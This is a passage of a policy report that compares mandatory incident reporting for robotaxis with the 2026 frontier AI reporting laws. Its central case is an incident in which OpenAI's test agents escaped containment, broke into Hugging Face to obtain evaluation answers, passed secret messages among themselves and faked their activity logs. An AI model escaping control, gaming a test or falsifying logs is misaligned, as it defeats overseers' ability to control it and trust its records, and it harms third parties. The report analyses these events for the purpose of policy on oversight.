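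Cruise also had to give investigators its own records. The *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, five of which were collisions. For every crash that might have been reported under the order, the company therefore had records of more than 200 conflicts that did not end in a collision, and nobody outside had seen them.

A year later, in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer supervision. It also had to add details to four other crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. California's Public Utilities Commission had already fined it $112,500. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

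The fines came to about $2.1 million, which would hardly deter a company of that size. Losing the permits did far more damage. The deterrent came from a state agency that could shut down the service. That agency acted on information that a federal agency had obtained by checking a report against video.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA began an inquiry into Tesla because many of the company's reports described crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla should have filed most of them within one or five days of learning of the crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

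On 25 September the agency sent Tesla a formal request for information, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). It doesn't appear to have announced any outcome in the 14 months since. If each late report were 120 days overdue, the maximum fine at the rates in the current order would be about $3.3 million per report, and 42 reports would reach the $139 million limit. A penalty on that scale seems unlikely, but if the inquiry stays open indefinitely, other companies will learn that reporting late costs little.

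Anyone can spot a late batch of reports by comparing the crash dates with the report dates, but missing reports are harder to find. Tesla learns about many crashes from data that its cars transmit, and the Office of Senator Markey points out in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. The most severe crashes are therefore among the most likely to be missing from the automatic data, although Tesla must still report them if it hears of them another way. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reports that Tesla has acknowledged that limits in its data may have led to under-reporting.

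NHTSA's Tesla case about poor visibility began in October 2024 with four crash reports and covered about 2.4 million cars. By July 2026, when the agency sent *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it had moved the case to its second, more demanding stage and had nine crashes on file, one of them fatal. The case now covers about 3.2 million cars. Nine crashes among that many cars could mean that the problem is small or that the crashes are badly counted.

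Carmakers whose vehicles transmit no crash data hear of a crash only if a driver, the police or a lawyer tells them. They may therefore file fewer reports than Tesla even if their systems are no safer.

### Early-warning reports and the ignition switch

Carmakers already had to report safety data to NHTSA when it wrote the order. After Firestone tyres fitted to Ford vehicles failed and killed more than 200 people, Congress passed a law in 2000 that led to early-warning reports. Every quarter since 2003, large manufacturers have had to send NHTSA lists of claims about deaths and injuries, along with counts of complaints, warranty claims and field reports for each main part of the vehicle.

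The system failed in the case of a deadly defect in some small GM cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt. Their ignition switches could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM did not begin to recall the cars until February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA had relevant data for years. In 2007 one of its managers proposed investigating why airbags had not inflated in Cobalts and a similar model, but a panel decided that the data showed no clear trend. Staff reviewed the question in 2010 and again took no action. By then the agency had a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal 2006 crash that linked the airbags' failure to the position of the ignition switch. GM, meanwhile, withheld from the agency what its own engineers knew. It paid a $35 million penalty in 2014 for not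 reporting the defect in time, and $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case.

In June 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of how NHTSA had handled the warnings. Part of the problem was that manufacturers sorted reports into about two dozen broad categories and had a lot of freedom in choosing between them, so they could file reports about the same faulty switch under the electrical system, the engine or the airbags. NHTSA also did little to check whether the reports were complete or accurate.

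The agency also analysed the reports badly. The audit found that it did not follow standard statistical practice when it looked for unusual patterns, and that some of the staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics. One person did the initial screening of consumers' complaints, at about 330 a day, or a minute and a half each, and set aside roughly nine in ten. Managers often did not record why they had decided against an investigation, so nobody could review the decision later. Staff also did not understand that the airbags depended on the switch, so the trooper's report meant little to them.

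The early-warning reports were largely counts by category, so readers had to guess at the cause. A report under the 2021 order describes a single crash soon after it happened, and investigators can ask for the video. NHTSA says the older reports would not have worked for automated vehicles because they do not show which vehicles have automated systems, arrive only quarterly, and include deaths only when someone has made a claim. But a better form does not fix the problems with the people reading the reports, which also contributed to the failure of the early-warning system.

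### What crashes have that software incidents lack

A crash is a physical impact, so a company needs little judgement to decide whether one has happened. Hospital staff, by contrast, missed many harms because they did not think of them as harm. A crash also leaves evidence, including damaged vehicles and often video from the car. Other people, such as the police, the other driver and witnesses with phones, usually know about it and can contradict the company. NHTSA can act on what it learns because federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, including software defects, and lets the agency order a recall if they refuse. That power is probably why Cruise agreed to a recall it thought unnecessary.

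Incidents involving other AI software often have none of these features. If a chatbot encourages someone to harm himself over several weeks, there is no moment of impact, and the developer has to decide whether the conversation was harmful enough to count. The developer also holds the main evidence, the conversation log. Perhaps nobody else knows about the conversation unless a relative finds it on the person's phone. A developer could correct the model with an update, much as Cruise and Avride corrected their cars, but no general US law requires it to.

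Some AI incidents are more like crashes. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the victim has its own records and good reason to complain. The Cruise case also shows how much oversight of crashes depends on the operator's own evidence. Many people outside the company knew about the crash, which gave NHTSA a reason to ask for Cruise's video, but the agency needed that video to learn about the dragging.

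### Judging the order

The reports are probably more complete than adverse-event reports, since NHTSA can check them against police reports, press coverage and complaints. But nobody has measured how many crashes are missing, and NHTSA says companies sometimes mislabeled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. The agency has declined to require independent verification because it would delay the reports.

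The agency uses the crash reports, as its investigations show, and so do outsiders. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, judged that only 22% of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. Most of the reports therefore describe crashes that police records would probably have missed. The researchers had to read the narratives by hand, and they warned that this would become unsustainable as the number of crashes grew. Outsiders cannot do it when a company has had the narrative withheld. The researchers also had to get Waymo's mileage elsewhere to calculate crash rates, because the order does not require companies to report it.

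NHTSA's case files provide better evidence on whether mandatory reporting leads to new cases than those of any other regime examined so far. The Avride and Cruise braking investigations began with reports under the order and ended in recalls. Without the order, NHTSA would probably have found both problems later, if at all. The school-bus case and the Autopilot investigation show that it would still have found some large problems.

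The companies in those cases did change their conduct, by replacing the software in their whole fleets. It is unknown whether the order has made companies more careful before a crash. It has covered the whole industry since 2021, so there is no comparison group, and the evidence that Cruise's cars braked hard less often after the update came from Cruise itself. The reporting also has not removed the need for rules on driving itself. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is now writing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

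## What the frontier AI reporting laws require and how they met their first test

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority. California's took effect in January 2026 and faced its first serious test that July, when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, whereas a robotaxi operator has to tell NHTSA about a crash that causes more than about $1,000 of damage.

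### What each law requires

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, in Article 44-B of the General Business Law, is similar. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained using more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out how developers can comply with the EU Act.

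| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
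| How fast | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| What the public sees | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | A yearly report by the new office | No routine publication, and officials must protect trade secrets |

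Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same reporting trigger as the other two states' laws. All three define "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report, but its fines apply only to large ones, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The report that California requires is short. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, it must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but the reporting section sets no deadline for these reviews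 and gives the office no power to demand documents. Companies file through a portal linked from the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers also use the portal to send regular summaries of the risks from their own use of their models.

California exempts the reports from its public records law, though officials can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The yearly summary must be anonymised and not endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Since few companies are frontier developers, the office may have to remove so much detail to hide a company's identity that readers learn little.

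The EU code requires much more. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists patterns from a developer's monitoring, including data on near misses, among the contents of a report. If a developer lacks some of the facts at first, it has to record what is missing and file anyway. The code also requires an update at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

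- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act's first major amendment, which Faegre Drinker (2026) reported as coming into force in early August, postponed the high-risk rules, including this duty, until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead on the original dates. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of these models on 2 August 2026, less than two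 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

The following dates come mainly from Arnold and Llerena and from Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet.

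| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| June to July | Agents gain unauthorised internet access and later attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 10 August | A committee of California's legislature holds a hearing |
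| Late August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |
| September | California's attorney general announces an investigation and serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

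OpenAI seems to have learned of the attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit, attributes this account to OpenAI itself. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. Any reporting duty would therefore have run into trouble, because a firm has to notice an event before it can report it. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time.

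After the disclosure, OpenAI gave access to two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board.

According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited this inquiry to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. In the Cruise case, by contrast, NHTSA asked for the car's video and discovered what the company had left out.

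Later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to the California complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

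### Why California did not require a report

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm.

| Category in SB 53 | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | Nobody died or was injured |
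| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below this scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to defeat its controls or monitoring | Arguable |

The deception category also requires that the deception take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the incident might meet one or more of the category's conditions but doubted that it met them all.

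At the time, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators have since supplied some of the missing evidence, because an agent that fakes its activity log is deceiving anyone who relies on it. The case for deception now looks stronger than it did when Snow gave the state's answer, about two weeks before the investigators published.

The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because it covers tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena read the clause the same way and considered this condition at least arguably met, although the broadcaster KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

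Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either side of whether this incident met it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table, through conduct such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or an escape from its developer's control. The agents did both, but at a tiny fraction of that scale, and Arnold and Llerena see only a distant link between this event and mass casualties. But the clause concerns the risk that an incident reveals, and hundreds of agents had left a supposedly sealed test without their developer noticing.

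But the company decides first whether an incident qualifies, and it has good reason to choose an interpretation that doesn't require a report. SB 53 also requires the developer to explain why an incident qualifies. To report an incident it is unsure about, a company therefore has to argue in writing to the state that its own model has shown an increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk, while the law requires the developer to answer those questions before filing.

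A report would have added little in this case. If OpenAI learned of the attack by 16 July, it would have had until 31 July to file, which was ten days after it told the public. The report would have been confidential and could have been a paragraph long. A duty to report would have mattered more for the 50 or so losses of control that OpenAI had not made public, and for incidents at companies that have disclosed nothing.

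New York's law will not close this gap in January. It sets a shorter deadline for the same narrow set of events.

### Why the EU's AI Office heard about it

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

One weakness is the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack counts only if it leads to one of these results, and it's unclear whether access to five datasets would be enough. The code of practice names cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them, so developers that have signed it have a clearer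 duty than those that have not, such as Meta, which declined to sign in 2025.

The other weakness is that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its developer puts it on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules, which contradicts Herbosch and Bastians. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems.

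The disagreement may arise partly because the incident involved two models, which Arnold and Llerena describe as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had reporting duties for it regardless of the other model's status. If only the unreleased model had escaped, a company could more easily have argued that the Act did not apply. Developers tend to run their most capable models internally first, so the next incident could well involve only an unreleased model.

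OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office does not settle the legal question, because a company can notify as a precaution. The Commission or a court would have to rule on the exemption, or lawmakers could amend it. MLex reports that some lawmakers and legal experts were already asking in September whether the Act needed an update.

### Letters, a subpoena and a lawsuit

American officials acted on what the companies and the press had made public. In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the attorneys general also asked about earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other systems, and suggested that the company might have violated state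 and federal law. They also wanted OpenAI to protect employees who report wrongdoing, and to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The letter had no reporting law behind it. It did put OpenAI on notice that destroying records could get it into legal trouble.

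California went further when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for records at the end of September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The two sides disagree about how OpenAI responded. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI provided public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to describe in detail all the incidents it knew of. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling.

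In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

California filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November, and the complaint's cover lists two legal bases. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and California argues that unsafe testing puts everyone with an internet-connected system at risk.

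The cover does not cite SB 53. This is slightly surprising because, besides requiring incident reports, the Act prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and penalises large developers that do not follow their own published safety frameworks. The complaint similarly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so California could still rely on SB 53 indirectly. The state may have decided that older laws with decades of court decisions behind them were safer to use.

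Consumer-protection law is not a perfect fit either. In a separate report, MLex (2026) described doubts about whether it covers internal tests of products that nobody has bought. California seems to answer that OpenAI made safety promises to paying customers while it ran the tests. That argument depends on the company's public statements, so it would be weaker against a developer that had made none.

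The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would bring penalties of $2.5 billion for each defendant. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than a penalty at the lower end of that range.

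Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court over the same attack before the state did.

### The federal response

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so federal officials had no reporting duty to enforce. A White House task force demanded immediate disclosure, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, set out voluntary practices with security agencies. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for answers. Mission Local reports that congressional demands for key records had achieved little by early September.

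A company faces no fine for ignoring a voluntary practice, but federal guidance could still affect California's law. SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The federal standard need not require any report to California, so if the office designated such guidance, a federal agency might receive the reports and the state might not.

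### Was SB 53 too narrow?

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That limit is sensible, since reports of every minor breach would make the serious ones harder to notice. But the Hugging Face incident was unusual because the developer's own models carried out the attack after escaping its control. SB 53 covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury.

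Governor Gavin Newsom's office argued that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Under the law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who the law covers. But changing what developers must report would take a new act of the legislature, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no general power to change what triggers a report.

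The law's critics include its author, state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident. It would have required reports when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. This is probably easier to satisfy than SB 53's deception clause, because it doesn't require showing that the model deceived anyone. But it would have left room for much the same argument about how far one break-in increases the risk of a catastrophe. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, so he also had a reason to emphasise that events had proved him right.

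SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the think tank Encode AI, argued that these might have helped prevent such incidents. The leaders of OpenAI, the company at the centre of the incident, had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they called for SB 53 to be strengthened. The law's author also wants it strengthened.

### The AI laws and the four questions

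Nobody outside the emergency office can tell whether California's reports are complete. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Under the state's reading of the law, a developer could lose control of hundreds of agents without having to file a report, so even full compliance might produce no reports. The best check so far is OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents, but that figure, like the reports, came from the company, and OpenAI provided it only after the attorney general's office began to investigate.

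It is too early to judge whether officials use the reports. The emergency office must produce yearly summaries starting in January 2027. If the first one gives the number of incidents reviewed, readers will at least learn whether the office has received any reports.

No enforcement case over the incident is known to have begun with a mandatory report. OpenAI's notification went to Brussels. In the United States, the attorneys general started from the companies' public statements and press reports. The attorneys general would probably have acted just as quickly without SB 53.

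OpenAI says it has since isolated its test environments further, tightened restrictions on internet access and added monitoring. These changes followed an embarrassing attack and weeks of publicity, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a reporting duty. The aftermath may also discourage openness. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information face closer scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents and California sued it, partly over others it had not disclosed, so another developer might conclude that it is safer to disclose none.

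## Choosing what must be reported, and by whom

A reporting rule has to specify which events it covers and who must report them. California's AI law covers so few events that OpenAI did not have to report the escape of hundreds of agents, while the FDA receives more than two million reports a year under medical device rules. The choice of who must report matters more for AI than for cars or drugs because several companies often share responsibility for one AI product.

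### Three triggers and four events

A trigger can require actual harm, a near miss, or the breach of a safety limit, meaning a line that the developer has stated in writing its system will not cross. Suppose an invented developer has these four events in a month:

- A user follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine dose and spends two nights in hospital.
- An AI agent gets out of a closed test environment and onto the internet, and engineers shut it down before it does any damage.
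- A user asks for help making a dangerous pathogen, and a filter blocks the reply.
- A chatbot misreads a tax rule, and a small business that relied on the answer pays a $4,000 penalty.

The harm trigger covers death, hospital treatment and damage of at least $1 million. The near-miss trigger covers events that could have caused harm on that scale but did not. The developer has also filed three safety limits: test agents never reach the internet, the filter stops at least 99% of requests about pathogens, and no more than two tax answers in 1,000 are wrong.

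| Event | Actual harm | Near miss | Breach of a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | Caught, if the developer hears of it | Missed, because the harm happened | Missed, because no limit covers medical advice |
| Escape | Missed | Caught, if someone judges that serious harm was possible | Caught |
| Blocked request | Missed | Depends on the definition | Missed, because the filter worked |
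| Wrong tax answer | Missed, because $4,000 is too little | Missed | Caught only if such errors exceed the limit |

A rule that requires a report when harm occurs is the easiest to apply, but the report comes late, and the developer may never see the harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, or a user gets real help with a weapon, any resulting harm will happen outside the developer's systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues for reporting before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the risk and its result.

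Whether a blocked request must be reported as a near miss depends on how the rule defines the term. Wei and Heim generally reserve it for events in which something beyond the system's control prevented the harm, such as a social media platform removing an AI-generated fake before it spread. A request blocked by the developer's own filter would not count under this definition. But they also quote a definition for chemical accidents from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which includes harm averted by "a planned control measure or by chance". Under that wording, a developer with millions of users might have to file thousands of reports a day about requests its filter blocked as intended.

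It takes less judgement to tell whether an agent has broken a safety limit, such as a ban on internet access. But companies write their own limits, and if they must report breaches, they have a reason to write few limits and keep them vague. The regulator should probably set some itself. California already penalises large developers that break their published safety frameworks, but does not require them to report the breach. Adding that requirement would be a fairly small change.

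A drafter can also name particular events and require a report of each one, whatever its consequences. Governments must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat three AI events similarly: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model.

### Harm that builds up

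None of these triggers handles the tax answer well, because the error matters mainly if it is common. If the same misreading cost 3,000 businesses $4,000 each, the total loss would be $12 million, but a law that counts each customer's loss separately would never require a report.

Gomez and colleagues designed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tested them on ten incidents. The criteria referred five for a response, produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. They worked well when the harm was sudden and severe and the AI system's part in it was clear. They worked less well for fake sexual images made by the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. No single image scored as severe, and the criteria flagged the case only because one of them groups incidents that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues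 also chose the incidents, so the successes are weaker evidence than the difficulties.

The EU already requires this sort of grouping in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act makes firms add up computer failures with the same root cause, then apply numerical tests, such as whether the failures affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours. An AI law could use the same method with different thresholds.

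Grouping doesn't help when a harm has no beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. Requiring a report for each case would trigger reports constantly, but requiring a distinct event would never trigger one. Gomez and colleagues suggest using the method banks use for fraud, which is to track losses against a baseline and escalate when they pass a set tolerance.

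In the invented example, suppose the developer checks a random 5,000 tax answers each week. At the limit of two errors in 1,000, it would expect ten wrong answers, and a week with 13 would be unremarkable. If the law required a report at 20, chance alone would lead to a report less than once in five years on average. If the error rate doubled to four in 1,000, a report would be required in about half of all weeks, so the regulator would normally receive one within a month.

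Mandatory reporting of a harm only works if someone can measure it, and developers have not agreed how to measure psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on overlapping but different things, so a regulator could not compare the figures.

### The remaining choices

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices.

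| Choice | Options | What the nine industries tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Pursue them through separate systems |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments, reporting to a regulator or another body | Have companies report to a regulator when reporting is mandatory |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Keep safety and rights apart |
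| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Require reports of severe harm and invite reports of near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Use both |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Identify companies, at least to the regulator |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Act on mandatory reports, share lessons from voluntary ones |

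A hazard here is a dangerous property, such as a model's ability to write malware, and a hazardous situation is one in which the model could use that ability. Neither is an event with a clear date that would prompt a report. Developers and outside testers find hazards by looking for them, and a separate channel or a periodic filing probably suits these findings better than an incident report.

Choosing whether companies must report harms to safety or to rights is harder for AI than for dams. The EU's AI Act includes both in its definition of a serious incident, so a company doesn't have to decide whether a biased medical system, for example, has caused a safety problem or a rights problem. But while a company can usually tell whether someone has died, a court may have to decide whether it has infringed a law on fundamental rights. Periodic outcome reports, like those on mortgages, are a better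 way to find discrimination than incident reports, because a single refusal rarely reveals it.

### The case for near misses and internal events

Near misses are much more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. An industry that learns only from disasters has few cases to learn from, and with advanced AI nobody would want to wait for more disasters.

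*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends making reports of near misses mandatory and covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its argument rests on how the public learned of that summer's incidents, including an attempt by AI agents to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The public heard about them from researchers, government testers, companies that agents had breached and AI firms that chose to disclose them. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but GovAI concludes that these have important gaps.

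The argument for covering internal use is strong even without these examples. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers are usually the first to use their own models, and that the versions they use internally are often more capable than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards. A reporting duty that begins when a model goes on sale therefore misses a risky period.

It is less clear whether near-miss reports should be mandatory. The most admired near-miss system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is voluntary. Pilots and other aviation staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes the reporters' names. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, given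 how hard they compete and how little they have shared about their models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates formal incident reporting from voluntary information sharing. It gives early findings from a company's attacks on its own models as an example of what a developer might share informally. Such briefings could be useful, and companies may be more candid in them. But they let the company choose what officials hear, which mandatory reporting is supposed to prevent.

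A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only formal risk assessments can lead to a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, developers have a reason to do fewer. The same would be true of monitoring, so a law that covers internal incidents also needs to require some monitoring.

### Vagueness and cost

"Could have caused serious harm" is vague, and companies tend to interpret vague wording in their own favour. Herbosch and Bastians report that OpenAI did not notify Europe's AI Office of a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. They suggest that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

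A precise exception can weaken a reporting requirement as much as vague wording can. Many American states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, so companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that states that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. It also found that requiring companies to report breaches to the state attorney general cut complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. This is better evidence of changed conduct than most reporting regimes can offer, because the complaints came from consumers, not from the companies filing reports. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, though Kesari could not observe it directly.

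Cost seems a weaker objection, at least for short factual reports. NHTSA estimates that filing a crash report costs a company about $250. Investigating why an agent escaped costs far more, but a responsible developer would have to do that anyway. Duplicate reporting requirements are a more reasonable complaint. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, across 22 agencies.

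### Do more reports drown the useful ones?

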